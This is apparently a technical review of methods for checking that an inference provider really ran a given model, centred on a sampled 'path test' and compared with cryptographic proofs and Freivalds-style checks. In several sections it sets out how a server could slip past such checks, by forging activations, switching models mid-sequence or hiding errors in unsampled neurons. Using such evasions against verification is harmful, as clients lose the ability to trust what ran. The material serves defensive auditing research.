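Lim and Yong acknowledge this gap in their own protocol, which cuts the computation into chunks, commits to the values at the boundaries between chunks, and gives full cryptographic proofs for the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer and for a few random others. They note that they do not encode the trace with an error-correcting code, which would turn one invalid step into many detectable errors. For the 70-billion-weight Llama-2-70B, they sample 3 of the 161 chunks that don't touch the prompt or the answer, so a single invalid chunk among these goes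 undetected with probability 158/161. Each sampled proof covers every neuron in its chunk, whereas the path test checks one neuron in every layer. Their method would therefore be more likely than the path test to find a single wrong neuron, but less likely to find a layer full of them.

One can repair the theorem by weakening the definition. The proof only needs the test to reject far traces with high probability on average over random draws of M, the substitute and the query, not to reject every far trace. The toy trace or the network with one altered neuron then matters only as often as such substitutes occur. The union bound still works, but $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ now depends on both the path test and the population of substitutes. It will be small if ordinary retraining or quantisation leaves inconsistencies at most neurons, and large if it leaves them at only a few.

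### Estimating how often the test fails

The procedure that Anchuri and colleagues propose for estimating $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ matches this weaker definition. It starts from the candidate pairs of thresholds $(\delta_{\text{out}}, \delta_{\text{trace}})$ obtained by running M and a substitute on many queries. For one candidate pair, it then works as follows:

1. Keep the queries on which the average difference between the two traces exceeds $\delta_{\text{trace}}$.
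2. For each of these queries, run the path test on the substitute's trace many times, for example 50, and record the share of runs that accept.
3. Average these shares over the queries. The result is the estimate of $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$.

The procedure tries the candidates in increasing order of $\delta_{\text{out}}$ and stops at the first whose estimate is below a chosen limit, such as 0.05. This gives the smallest output error for which the test seems reliable enough. On the toy trace, about 25 of 50 runs would accept, so the procedure would discard the candidate.

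The estimate is somewhat cautious, because it averages only over the far traces, while the theorem needs the probability that a trace is far and the test accepts it. But the average can also hide queries on which a substitute always passes. Suppose one substitute passes 5 per cent of paths on every query, and another passes every path on 5 per cent of queries and none on the rest. Both have an estimated $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ of 0.05. Checking two independent paths per query reduces the error to 0.25 per cent for the first substitute, but the error for the second stays at 5 per cent however many paths are checked. The per-query shares from step 2 would distinguish the two cases, so it is worth looking at them before averaging.

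The procedure also chooses thresholds and estimates the error on the same queries, which makes the result look better than it is because the procedure stops at the first candidate that happens to score well. Using new queries for the final estimate would fix this. The estimate also depends on the tolerance, which the printed procedure doesn't specify.

Anchuri and colleagues support the path test by measuring separation values on real models, but they have not yet reported an estimate of $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ to use in the theorem.

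### Three guarantees, from weakest to strongest

The theorem covers a server that runs a substitute model and honestly commits to the substitute's trace. Anchuri and colleagues call this guarantee other-model soundness. They also define two stronger guarantees, which differ in what the server may make up. In all three, the test must have probability at most $\varepsilon$ of accepting an output far from M's.

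In **other-model soundness**, the server draws a substitute model from a given distribution, runs it on the query, and submits the resulting output and trace. This describes a provider who has replaced the model to save money but has not tried to fool the test.

Under **strong other-model soundness**, the server must still return the substitute's output, but it may commit to any trace. Because it knows M's weights, it can search for a trace that ends in that output and passes as many of M's checks as possible.

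**Full soundness.** The server may claim any output and commit to any trace.

In the toy network, forging activations can halve the chance of detection. Suppose a different substitute has $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) = 4$, $h_2 = 3$ and therefore $y = 10$. Its real trace is inconsistent at both hidden neurons, so checking any path detects the substitution. But the server can keep the output of 10 and claim $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 3.5$. The output check passes, since $3 + 2 \cdot 3.5 = 10$, and so does the check at $h_1$. Only the check at $h_2$ fails, so checking one random path detects the forgery half the time.

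If the server may also choose the output, it can claim any number at the same risk. To claim 1,003, it sets $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 500$. The server doesn't need to search for these values, because it only has to solve one equation for one neuron. Forging a deep network's activations this way is harder when the server wants a particular output and can change only a few activations, but the example shows that the path test doesn't prevent such forgeries in general.

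Anchuri and colleagues say that their analysis of other-model soundness extends to full soundness for classifiers with two possible answers, because the server can only flip the answer. This restriction brings full soundness close to strong other-model soundness, but it doesn't seem enough, because the server can still forge the trace and the trace separation property only covers traces that real networks produce. The researchers regard full soundness for language models as an open problem. The path test detected all the forged traces they tried to build, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it would detect better forgeries.

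### What the test costs

Anchuri and colleagues compared the path test on Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, a 2024 system that produces cryptographic proofs of language model inference. They timed both on a desktop with an RTX 3090 graphics card and took zkLLM's proof size from its own paper.

| | zkLLM | Path test |
|---|---|---|
| Server's extra work | 388.3 s to prove | 5.8 ms to commit |
| Client's verification | 2.36 s | 12.44 ms |
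| Size of the proof | 183 kB | about 3.4 MB |

Compared with zkLLM, the path test reduces the server's extra work by a factor of about 67,000 and the client's by about 190, but its proof is about 19 times larger. After committing, the server needs another 0.007 milliseconds for each set of values it reveals. The two methods offer very different guarantees, because zkLLM covers the whole computation and the path test covers one neuron per layer. The commitment is also for 64 positions of text, and the paper doesn't give the corresponding length for the zkLLM run.

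The size of the proof follows from how the server builds the commitment. The server hashes each row of the 192 recorded tables as a unit, where a row holds the 4,096 activations at one position in the text. A path reveals one row from each table. At four bytes per number, the rows take up $192 \times 4{,}096 \times 4 \approx 3.14$ million bytes, which is the reported uncompressed size. Compression halves this to 1.6 MB, the hashes add about 0.1 MB, and the weights double the total.

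Each proof also reveals some of the model's weights, which is a problem for a provider that keeps its model secret. If a path needs as many weights as activations, one proof reveals about 786,000 weights, and roughly 9,000 proofs without overlap would reveal all 7 billion. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping each path in a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the equations hold without revealing the numbers. They expect this to take less computation than proving the whole model's computation, because a path is so much smaller.

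zkLLM is no longer a good stand-in for full cryptographic proofs. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves all 64 layers of a 32-billion-weight model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. Per weight and token, his system takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM, though part of this gain comes from better hardware. If the whole factor applied to Llama-2-7B, proving would take 6 to 10 seconds, which is still over a thousand times the 5.8 milliseconds for a commitment. The comparison of sizes is reversed, however. The proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. For a client who needs certainty about one important answer, a minute or two of proving may now be an acceptable price. For a provider that answers millions of queries an hour, it is probably still far too much.

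### Attention, normalisation and residual connections

The path test as published assumes that each neuron takes a weighted sum of neurons in the layer directly below. Language models such as Llama-2-7B also use three other kinds of steps. The tester can recompute these too, but they greatly change both the number of values it must read and the route of the path.

Normalisation is the easiest step to check. Llama-2 divides the 4,096 activations at one position by their root mean square and multiplies each result by a learned weight. Each normalised value therefore has all 4,096 activations as parents but uses only one weight. The server already reveals whole rows, so this check adds almost no overhead.

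A residual connection adds the input of a sub-layer to its output, so each sum has just two parents. The sum is trivial to check, but the path can continue through either parent. Choosing between them with equal probability would make half of all paths bypass the sub-layer, even if every neuron inside it were inconsistent. The path should instead always go through the sub-layer. This loses nothing, because the sub-layer starts from the same values that the connection carries past it. Lim and Yong handle the problem by ending a chunk after every such addition, so that each chunk contains a whole sub-layer and the connection around it.

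Attention takes the most work to check because it combines information from different positions in the text. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a similar audit, which recomputes random entries of a committed state from the state before it. To check an ordinary sub-layer, the auditor needs only the previous state of the same token, but to check attention, the auditor needs the previous states of all tokens.

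Each attention layer in Llama-2-7B has 32 heads. At every position, a head has a query, a key and a value, each a list of 128 numbers. The head takes the dot product of the current query with the key of each position up to the current one, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax step), and uses these weights to average the values. To recompute one number of a head's output at position 64, the tester needs 128 numbers from the query, 64 × 128 from the keys and 64 from the values, or 8,384 in total. At position 4,096, it needs more than half a million.

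Hashing whole rows makes this worse, because the tester has to read 64 complete rows each of keys and values, or about 2.1 MB for one attention layer and 67 MB for all 32. The uncompressed proof that Anchuri and colleagues measured is 3.14 MB, which is exactly one row for each table, so it does not contain the numbers needed for a full check of attention.

The MLP, the other type of sub-layer, has a similar problem. It expands each position from 4,096 to 11,008 activations and then shrinks it back. The recorded tables are all 4,096 wide, so they can't hold the expanded layer. To recompute one final value from the 4,096 inputs, a tester would need about 90 million weights, far more than the proof contains. Committing to the expanded layer as well would take less data, adding about 1.4 MB of activations per path before compression. The 192 tables amount to six for each of the model's 32 blocks,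 but the paper does not list which six or explain how a path crosses attention, normalisation and residual connections. The 3.4 MB figure is therefore best read as the amount of data needed for a partial check.

The softmax step also makes it harder to compare claimed and recomputed values. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that softmax produces floating-point numbers, so the usual exact check of a matrix product with a random vector no longer applies, and it uses an approximate check instead. Solberg keeps the check exact by redefining the whole model in integer arithmetic. This changes the model somewhat, since its most likely next token matches that of the 16-bit model at only 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text.

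To catch some substitutions, the path would also sometimes have to move to an earlier position in the text when it crosses an attention layer. In their language model experiments, Anchuri and colleagues pick random neurons in each layer at the last position. A deployed test that did the same would read the keys and values of earlier positions without checking where they came from. A server could then process the whole prompt with a quantised copy of M and switch to M for the last position. Every check on the path would pass, because the last position's activations would follow correctly from the wrong keys and values.

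## How far apart the traces of real models are

Anchuri and colleagues compared the traces of four pairs of related networks, three pairs of image classifiers and one pair of language models. In each pair, one network serves as M and the other as the substitute, and both process the same queries. The traces differed in all four pairs. But the researchers didn't measure the local residual, which a client computes in the path test, so the results are only indirect evidence that the test would catch these substitutes.

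### The separation value

What they measured is the separation value. For the neurons of layer $l$, it is

$$s_l = \big|\,\phi(W_l\,a_{l-1}) - \phi(W_l\,\tilde{a}_{l-1})\,\big|.$$

Here $W_l$ contains M's weights into layer $l$, and $a_{l-1}$ and $\tilde{a}_{l-1}$ are M's and the substitute's activations in the previous layer. The first term is M's true activation, and the second is the value a client would recompute from the substitute's trace. The local residual is the difference between this recomputed value and the claimed activation. A neuron's total error is the residual plus the error inherited from the previous layer, and $s_l$ is the size of the inherited part. A client can't compute $s_l$ without running M.

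The toy network used earlier to explain the path test shows how different the two quantities can be. Its substitute gets one hidden neuron wrong:

| Neuron | M's true value | Recomputed from claimed parents | Claimed value | Separation value | Local residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| $y$ | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The check fails only at $h_2$, where the separation value is zero, and passes at the output neuron, the only neuron with a nonzero separation value. In a large network, a layer whose weights are the same in the substitute also passes every check, however large its separation values are.

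Anchuri and colleagues mostly report the mean separation value along a path. In the toy network, both possible paths have a mean of 2, but the path through $h_1$ passes the test, so a positive mean on every path doesn't imply that the test would reject on every path.

A mean can also hide neurons on which the two networks agree, such as those that ReLU sets to zero in both. In one experiment with forged activations on a small ReLU network, the smallest separation value in each hidden layer was below 0.000001 for every sample, while the mean over each layer never fell below 0.000067.

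### Three pairs of image classifiers

The classifiers are copies of ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network with about 11 million weights. In the first pair, M distinguishes dogs from cats with 95 per cent accuracy, and the substitute distinguishes dogs from squirrels with 98 per cent accuracy. Anchuri and colleagues ran both on 3,522 photos of dogs and drew 50 random paths for each photo. The smallest mean separation value among the 176,100 paths was 0.070.

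In the second pair, both networks distinguish dogs from cats. They trained on the same cat photos but on separate sets of 1,500 dog photos. In the third pair, M distinguishes the Entlebucher from the Scottish Deerhound, and the substitute distinguishes the Bernese Mountain Dog from the Scottish Deerhound.

| Pair | Photos | Smallest path mean | Average path mean | Divergence at the middle-layer peak | Divergence at the final layer |
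|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs/cats and dogs/squirrels | 3,522 | 0.070 | not given | 0.285 | 0.245 |
| Dogs/cats with different dog photos | 2,509 | 0.081 | 0.302 | 0.269 | 0.268 |
| Dog breeds | 26 | 0.089 | 0.240 | 0.287 | 0.719 |

The traces of the networks with the same task are about as far apart as the traces of those with different tasks. The separation value therefore seems to reflect how the networks were trained more than what answers they give. This helps a client check which network ran, because even a substitute that gives the same answers leaves a different trace.

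It is weaker evidence for trace separation, which concerns only queries where the outputs are far apart. In the first experiment, every photo showed the class that both networks know, so both usually gave the right answer, "dog". The traces are unlikely to be closer together on photos where the answers differ, but the experiment doesn't rule this out.

The evidence is also smaller than the number of paths suggests. The breed experiment covers 6,500 paths, but they come from only 26 photos, and 250 paths through the same two traces provide little information about other photos.

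The last two columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the first pair, it was 0.0 at the first layer, 0.198 near the end of the first group of layers and 0.285 in the third group. It then fell to 0.093 in the fourth group and rose to 0.245 at the final layer. The early layers agreed, but the divergence did not grow steadily with depth.

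All three pairs have a zero at the first layer, but this may not mean much. The separation value there is always zero, because both terms apply M's weights to the same photo. If the researchers computed the divergence from the same substituted activations, as their description suggests, it would also have been zero for any substitute. They attribute the agreement to both networks having learned similar low-level features, but they describe ResNet-18 as pre-trained, so the two networks may have inherited these features from the same starting weights.

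The dip to 0.093 is also less reassuring for a server than it looks. The divergence measures only how often each activation value occurs across the photos, not which photos produced it. If a neuron outputs 1 on half the photos and 3 on the other half, and the substitute's neuron outputs 3 on the first half and 1 on the second, the divergence is zero even though the outputs differ on every photo.

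### A chat model and its base

In the language model experiment, M is the chat version of Llama-2-7B and the substitute is the base version from which Meta made it. The substitution is realistic because the base model lacks the chat model's safety training. The two models' weights are close, with a difference that averages 5.2 per cent of the matrix's Frobenius norm across 291 weight matrices.

Anchuri and colleagues ran both models on 25 text sequences and compared activations at the last position. The mean separation value was 0.013 in block 0, the first of the model's 32 blocks. It stayed below about 0.092 through block 8, ranged from 0.096 to 0.123 in blocks 9 to 24, and then rose to 0.181 in block 30 and 0.267 in block 31. The median was about 0.105.

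They conclude that all values above 0.01 are "clearly distinguishable", but they give no baseline to support this. They don't report the separation value between two honest runs of M on different hardware, which also differ slightly. They chose the noise floor of 0.0001 in their estimation procedure rather than measuring it. The meaning of 0.013 also depends on the size of the activations. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding changes a number near 1 by at most 0.0005, but it can change a number near 100 by 0.03.

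The sample is also small, at 25 sequences. Even if the traces were far apart on all of them, they could still be close on as many as 11 per cent of all queries (at 95 per cent confidence). The researchers tested only one language model, Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

The weight comparison may be better evidence for the path test than the separation values are. A substitute's real trace has residuals only where its weights differ from M's, and in the attention and MLP layers they differ by 6.3 to 6.6 per cent on average. If these changes affect a typical activation in proportion to their size, the residuals will be around 6 per cent of the activations, far more than the rounding of a single 16-bit number. This estimate is rough because the effect of a weight change also depends on its direction. Anchuri and colleagues could have checked it by computing the residuals from the activations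 they had already recorded.

### Why differences grow with depth

One reason is that errors accumulate from one neuron to the next. The earlier chain of three neurons has activations 2, 4 and 8. If a substitute's weights are all 1 per cent larger, its activations are about 2.02, 4.08 and 8.24. The separation values are then 0, 0.04 and 0.16, or 0, 1 and 2 per cent of M's activations. The local residual, by contrast, is 1 per cent of the recomputed value at every neuron.

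The Llama pair may behave similarly. Its MLP weights differ by nearly the same percentage from layer to layer, while its separation values rise about twentyfold from the first block to the last. If fine-tuning has changed the early weights as well as the late ones, a check of residuals in an early layer can fail as clearly as one in a late layer. Anchuri and colleagues rejected the test that checks a single random neuron partly because discrepancies usually appear only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. Their reason holds for separation values but not necessarily for residuals.

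Another reason is that fine-tuning may change late layers more. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in the OLMo2 family, from 1 to 32 billion weights, and in Mistral-7B. They found larger changes to the attention weights in the top layers. Their main measure of activations is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which many of the recent studies use. For each network, one makes a table $K$ of how similar each pair of queries looks at a given layer, after subtracting each neuron's average activation. CKA then compares the two tables:

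$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K\tilde{K})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(\tilde{K}^2)}}.$$

A CKA of 1 means the tables match apart from scale. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The distance between the average activations of the two versions stayed below 1 in most layers but rose to more than 12 in the last five.

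Part of that rise is probably due to scale. Zhao and colleagues also found that activations become much larger in roughly the last fifth of the layers, both before and after fine-tuning, so the same percentage error gives a larger absolute difference there. This could also inflate the late separation values in Llama-2-7B, since they are absolute differences too. But scale can't explain the fall in CKA, because CKA doesn't change when all activations grow by the same factor.

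The same paper proposes fine-tuning only the middle blocks, which would break the link between separation values and residuals. In a test on OLMo2-7B, this method scored 37.5 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 28 per cent for updating all layers. If the server substituted a model tuned this way, large separation values could carry through from the middle blocks to the top layers, which would still pass every check.

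### Where the pattern holds

Other recent studies have also mostly found the largest effects of fine-tuning in late layers. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports the largest change at the third-to-last layer, with a nearly identical pattern across layers in three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models and used each layer's activations to predict the answer, as if that layer were the last. Fine-tuning changed the predictions mainly in later layers.

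Li and colleagues found that attention patterns changed less regularly, and the layers where they changed most depended on the model and the task. The changes were also much smaller in Llama-2-7B than in Llama-3.2-1B, which has fewer parameters. If the changes keep shrinking as models get larger, a fine-tuned copy of a much larger model could be harder to detect than the Llama-2-7B results suggest.

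The type of fine-tuning also matters. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. A version fine-tuned to output continuous movements differed from the original mainly in the final third of its layers. Four versions fine-tuned this way on different sets of tasks were much closer to one another. The cosine similarities between their average activations were 0.998 to 0.999 at layer 16 and 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.998, two vectors of equal length differ by about 6 per cent of that length, so a tester might still detect the difference.

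*SliceFine* (2025) reports that activations stayed close to the original model's, even in the final layer, after fine-tuning on two paraphrase-recognition tasks. On sentiment and grammar tasks, activations in the upper layers moved further from the original as the fine-tuning changed more of the network.

The distance between two models' traces can also depend on the query. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. Their late layers produced similar activations on ordinary web text but different ones when the input was an instruction. A tester who can choose the queries should therefore include the kind of input that the suspected fine-tuning was meant to change. Separation measured on one kind of text may not hold on another.

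The clearest exception to the pattern comes from protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with QLoRA, which trains small additional matrices on top of a quantised copy. In most models, the two versions diverged in the late layers, but in Ankh Base they diverged in the early and middle layers and became similar again near the end. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the most affected layers may depend on the model's structure. It links susceptibility to fine-tuning with "change-point" layers, which it finds by using CKA to compare a model's layers with one another. A tester who checked only the last few layers might therefore miss a difference like the one in Ankh Base.

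### Separately trained networks

CKA does not reliably indicate how much the activations a tester reads at fixed locations would differ. It is one of the measures surveyed by Klabunde and colleagues that stay the same when the neurons are reordered or the activations are rotated, so it can equal 1 even if no activation in one network equals the corresponding activation in the other. It can also be high for unrelated models. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, measured a CKA of 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B, which come from different developers.

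FNF, short for Functional Network Fingerprint, is their alternative for detecting whether one model derives from another. The method borrows a technique from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that become active together:

1. Run both models on the same 10 samples of text and record the activations at the output of one transformer block in each.
2. In each model, find 64 groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together.
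3. Average the activations of each group at every token, which gives one sequence of numbers per group and sample.
4. Compare every group in one model with every group in the other using a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the activations and considers only their order. Average the result over the samples.
5. Take the highest of the 4,096 correlations as the score.

The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B had an FNF score of 0.949, which measures the similarity that remains after fine-tuning. Anchuri and colleagues used the path test, which detects the changes from fine-tuning, and found separation in every block of the same pair. Both results can hold because two groups of activations can rise and fall together while the individual activations differ.

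Liu and colleagues also applied the chat model's groups directly to other models, so that both averages came from neurons with the same numbers. This is closer to what a tester does:

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B-chat | Further training | Highest correlation between any two groups | Average correlation at the same neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 370 million tokens | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion tokens | 0.96 | 0.89 |
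| Code Llama | 500 billion tokens | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Amber | trained separately | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | trained separately | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Amber and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture as Llama-2-7B, but their developers trained them from scratch on other data. Their activations are unrelated to the chat model's at the same neurons. A server that submitted either model's real trace would probably fail checks throughout the network, because neither the weights nor the activations correspond to M's neuron by neuron.

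The distances for the derived models are harder to estimate. Because FNF uses ranks and averages over groups, a correlation of 0.89 can occur even with a mismatch at every neuron. FNF also takes activations from a single block, so we can't tell from these scores whether the differences grow with depth. The amount of further training doesn't predict how far a model has moved either. Vicuna had by far the least, but its correlation with the chat model is the lowest of the four.

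## How many locations must be sampled

Separation values don't tell a client how many checks to run. The number it needs is $p$, the share of possible checks that would fail on the server's trace. If the checks are independent, solving $1-(1-p)^k$ for $k$ gives the number needed for confidence $c$:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Share of checks that fail | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
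|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 1/4,096 | 12,270 | 18,861 |

For small $p$, 95 per cent confidence requires about $3/p$ checks and 99 per cent requires about $4.6/p$. Going from 95 to 99 per cent therefore requires only about 50 per cent more checks, while a tenfold drop in $p$ requires ten times as many.

A check can cover one neuron, one path through the network or a whole block of layers. The value of $p$ is still unknown for the path test on real models. If fine-tuning leaves a residual of around 6 per cent at most neurons, as the weight differences between the two Llama models suggest, $p$ is close to 1 and a single path would be enough. The last row of the table covers the opposite extreme, in which only one neuron in a layer of 4,096 is inconsistent.

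### What a path gains over random draws

A path makes one random draw from each layer of a fully connected network. If a share $p_l$ of the neurons in layer $l$ is inconsistent, it finds an inconsistency with probability

$$1 - \prod_{l=1}^{L}(1-p_l).$$

Small shares of inconsistent neurons are enough if they occur in many layers. If 10 per cent of the neurons in each of 32 layers are inconsistent, one path detects the substitute 97 per cent of the time. If every neuron in a layer is inconsistent, that layer's factor is zero, so a path always detects the substitute.

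When the layers are equally wide, a path is at least as likely to find an inconsistency as the same number of independent draws from the whole trace. The path's chance of missing every inconsistency is the product of the fractions of consistent neurons in each layer. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so an uneven spread of inconsistencies across layers can only lower that chance. For example, if half the neurons in one of 32 layers are inconsistent, a path has a 50 per cent chance of finding one, compared with 40 per cent for 32 independent draws. If the layers have different widths, a path can do worse, because it samples each neuron in the widest layer less often than uniform draws would.

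### One wrong neuron

Anchuri and colleagues point out that if a server falsifies a single neuron in the widest layer, of width $N$, one random path detects the change with probability $1/N$. With $k$ independent paths, the probability rises to $1-(1-1/N)^k$. For $N = 4{,}096$, it is only 2.4 per cent after 100 paths.

Sampling saves the client little work against such a server. The chance of finding a single bad neuron equals the share of the layer that the client has checked, and 12,270 random paths cover about 95 per cent of 4,096 neurons. If the client never visits the same neuron twice, it needs only 3,892 paths, but it still has to check 95 per cent of the layer.

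For Llama-2-7B, 4,096 is also too low. The expanded layer inside each MLP has 11,008 neurons, and the output layer has one for each of 32,000 tokens. Every layer also has a separate set of activations for each position in the text. If the server forges one activation at one of 64 positions, a path that picks its position at random hits the forgery with probability 1/262,144.

In the output layer, the client can do better by starting the path at the token that the server claims as its answer. This catches a server that has raised that token's score. But the server could lower the correct token's score so that the runner-up wins. The winning score is then accurate, and the client has no reason to check the score that was lowered.

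Anchuri and colleagues are also developing sampling strategies that favour the layers or neurons most sensitive to tampering. These should help detect substitutes that were not designed to evade the test. But a server operator who knows which neurons the client favours can put the error in other neurons.

### What the client actually reads

Each check in a fully connected network uses the activations of the entire previous layer, so to check a path through $d$ layers of width $N$, the client reads about $dN$ activations and $dN$ weights. With 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, that is 131,072 of each. The network has $dN^2$ weights, about 537 million, so the client reads $1/N$ of them.

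On a plain fully connected network, the path test checks very few neurons but reads nearly every activation, because $dN$ is the whole trace apart from one layer. The test saves weights and arithmetic. In the Llama-2-7B measurements, the saving on activations comes from the text positions, since the client reads one row out of 64 in each recorded table, or 1.6 per cent of the recorded trace.

Each extra path at the same position adds less data than the first because it needs no new activations, only new weights, which take up about half of the 3.4 MB proof. So 29 paths would take about 51 MB, and 299 paths about 510 MB. The 12,270 paths for a single bad neuron would take about 21 GB if the server sent each path's weights separately. The whole model is only about 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so a client that wanted this level of assurance would do better to download it.

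### Checking layers and blocks instead of neurons

Making each check cover more of the computation also raises $p$. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system that does this for both fine-tuning and inference. AFTune divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers and, during fine-tuning, a few consecutive training steps. The provider commits to the values at the boundaries between blocks. The client then picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with) recomputes each chosen block in full.

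If the provider has altered $b$ of $B$ blocks and the client samples $n$ different ones, the detection probability is

$$1 - \binom{B-b}{n}\Big/\binom{B}{n}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are altered, a 1 per cent sample, or 10 blocks, has about a 65 per cent chance of including an altered one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 29 blocks, as in the table above. The number of blocks sampled matters much more than the percentage. If a tenth of 10,000 blocks were altered, a 1 per cent sample would contain 100 blocks and would almost certainly include an altered one.

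Jin and colleagues also calculated detection probabilities for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 samples, with four layers and eight training steps per block:

| What the provider does | Blocks sampled | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaces every layer at one training step | 20% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
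| Poisons 10% of the training data | 10% of the input blocks | 97.8% |

Poisoned data enters only through the input blocks, so a client worried about poisoning should sample those blocks. The client then gets a much better result from far fewer checks, because $p$ is higher among the input blocks than in the whole computation.

For a single query, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B form eight blocks of four. If the provider has replaced the whole model, every block should fail, so checking one is enough. If a single neuron is wrong, a random block contains it with probability 1/8, compared with 1/4,096 for a random path through layers of 4,096 neurons. To check a block, the trusted hardware must recompute about an eighth of the model.

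*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) samples individual layers. Its protocol lets a model's owner estimate how useful someone else's dataset would be before buying it. One party commits to the activations of every layer on every input. The other then picks random inputs, and random layers for each, and receives a zero-knowledge proof that each chosen layer's activations follow from those of the layer before it.

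In their example, a model with 10 layers processes 100 inputs, and the cheating party has corrupted 10 of the inputs. Auditing 6 layers on each of 25 inputs covers 15 per cent of the computation and detects the cheating with a probability of just over 80 per cent. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which each corrupted input has only one wrong layer, so auditing 6 of its 10 layers finds the error 60 per cent of the time.

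How the auditor arranges these 150 checks makes little difference. Checking all 10 layers of 15 inputs would give about an 82 per cent chance of detection. But if only one input is corrupted, either arrangement has a 15 per cent chance of finding it, equal to the share of the computation checked.

Wong and colleagues say they require over 85 per cent detection when 15 per cent of inputs are corrupted. One of the settings they tested seems to fall slightly short. It audits one of three layers on 30 of 50 inputs, and their formula gives a detection rate of about 84 per cent, even when the number of corrupted inputs is rounded up from 7.5 to 8.

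### Checking a whole layer with one equation

A client that reads whole layers of activations can get more out of them than a path test does. Freivalds' algorithm, a classic randomised check for matrix multiplication, tests every neuron in a layer at once. Let $x$ be the layer's claimed input, $W$ the matrix of M's weights, and $z$ the claimed weighted sums before φ acts on them. An honest server has $z = Wx$. The client draws a random vector $r$ and checks whether

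$$r^\top z = (r^\top W)\,x.$$

If $z$ is wrong, the error $e = z - Wx$ has a nonzero entry $e_i$. The check passes only if $r^\top e = 0$. Once the client has drawn all the other entries of $r$, only one value of $r_i$ makes this true. If the client draws from a finite field $\mathbb{F}$, such as the integers modulo a prime, the check misses the error with probability at most $1/|\mathbb{F}|$, the bound that *Maverick* (2026) gives. With a prime near $2^{31}$, that is about one in two billion, however many of the 4,096 neurons are wrong.

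In the toy network used earlier, the inputs are 1 and 2, the hidden neurons' true sums are 3 and 1, and the server claims 3 and 3. With $r = (4, 7)$, the left-hand side is $4\cdot 3 + 7\cdot 3 = 33$. M's weights into the two neurons are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so $r^\top W = (-3, 11)$ and the right-hand side is $-3 + 22 = 19$. The two sides differ, so the check detects the error, as it would for any $r$ whose second entry isn't zero. A random path would detect it only half the time.

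*Maverick* also notes that when $x$ is a single vector, computing $r^\top W$ takes about as much work as computing $Wx$ directly, so the client gains nothing. *Slalom* (2018), a system for checking neural network computations on untrusted hardware, avoids this by computing $r^\top W$ once in advance, since the weights don't change between queries. Each check then takes one multiplication per entry of $x$ and $z$. For a layer of width 4,096, that is 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million.

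The server must not know $r$ when it chooses $z$, or it could pick an error $e$ for which $r^\top e = 0$. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) draws the random vector only after the claimed product is fixed. *Slalom* keeps $r$ secret and reuses it, which increases the chance of error at most $n$-fold over $n$ checks. With a prime near $2^{31}$, a million checks would raise the bound on that chance to about 1 in 2,100, so a client that reuses $r$ this often should choose a larger prime.

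A client with a laptop would need a trusted party to compute $r^\top W$ for every layer, perhaps the same party that publishes the root for M's weights. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, the client would then store about 262,000 numbers, roughly 1 MB, and the server would not have to send any weights. This seems better than the path test for the plain fully connected network, where the client reads the activations anyway.

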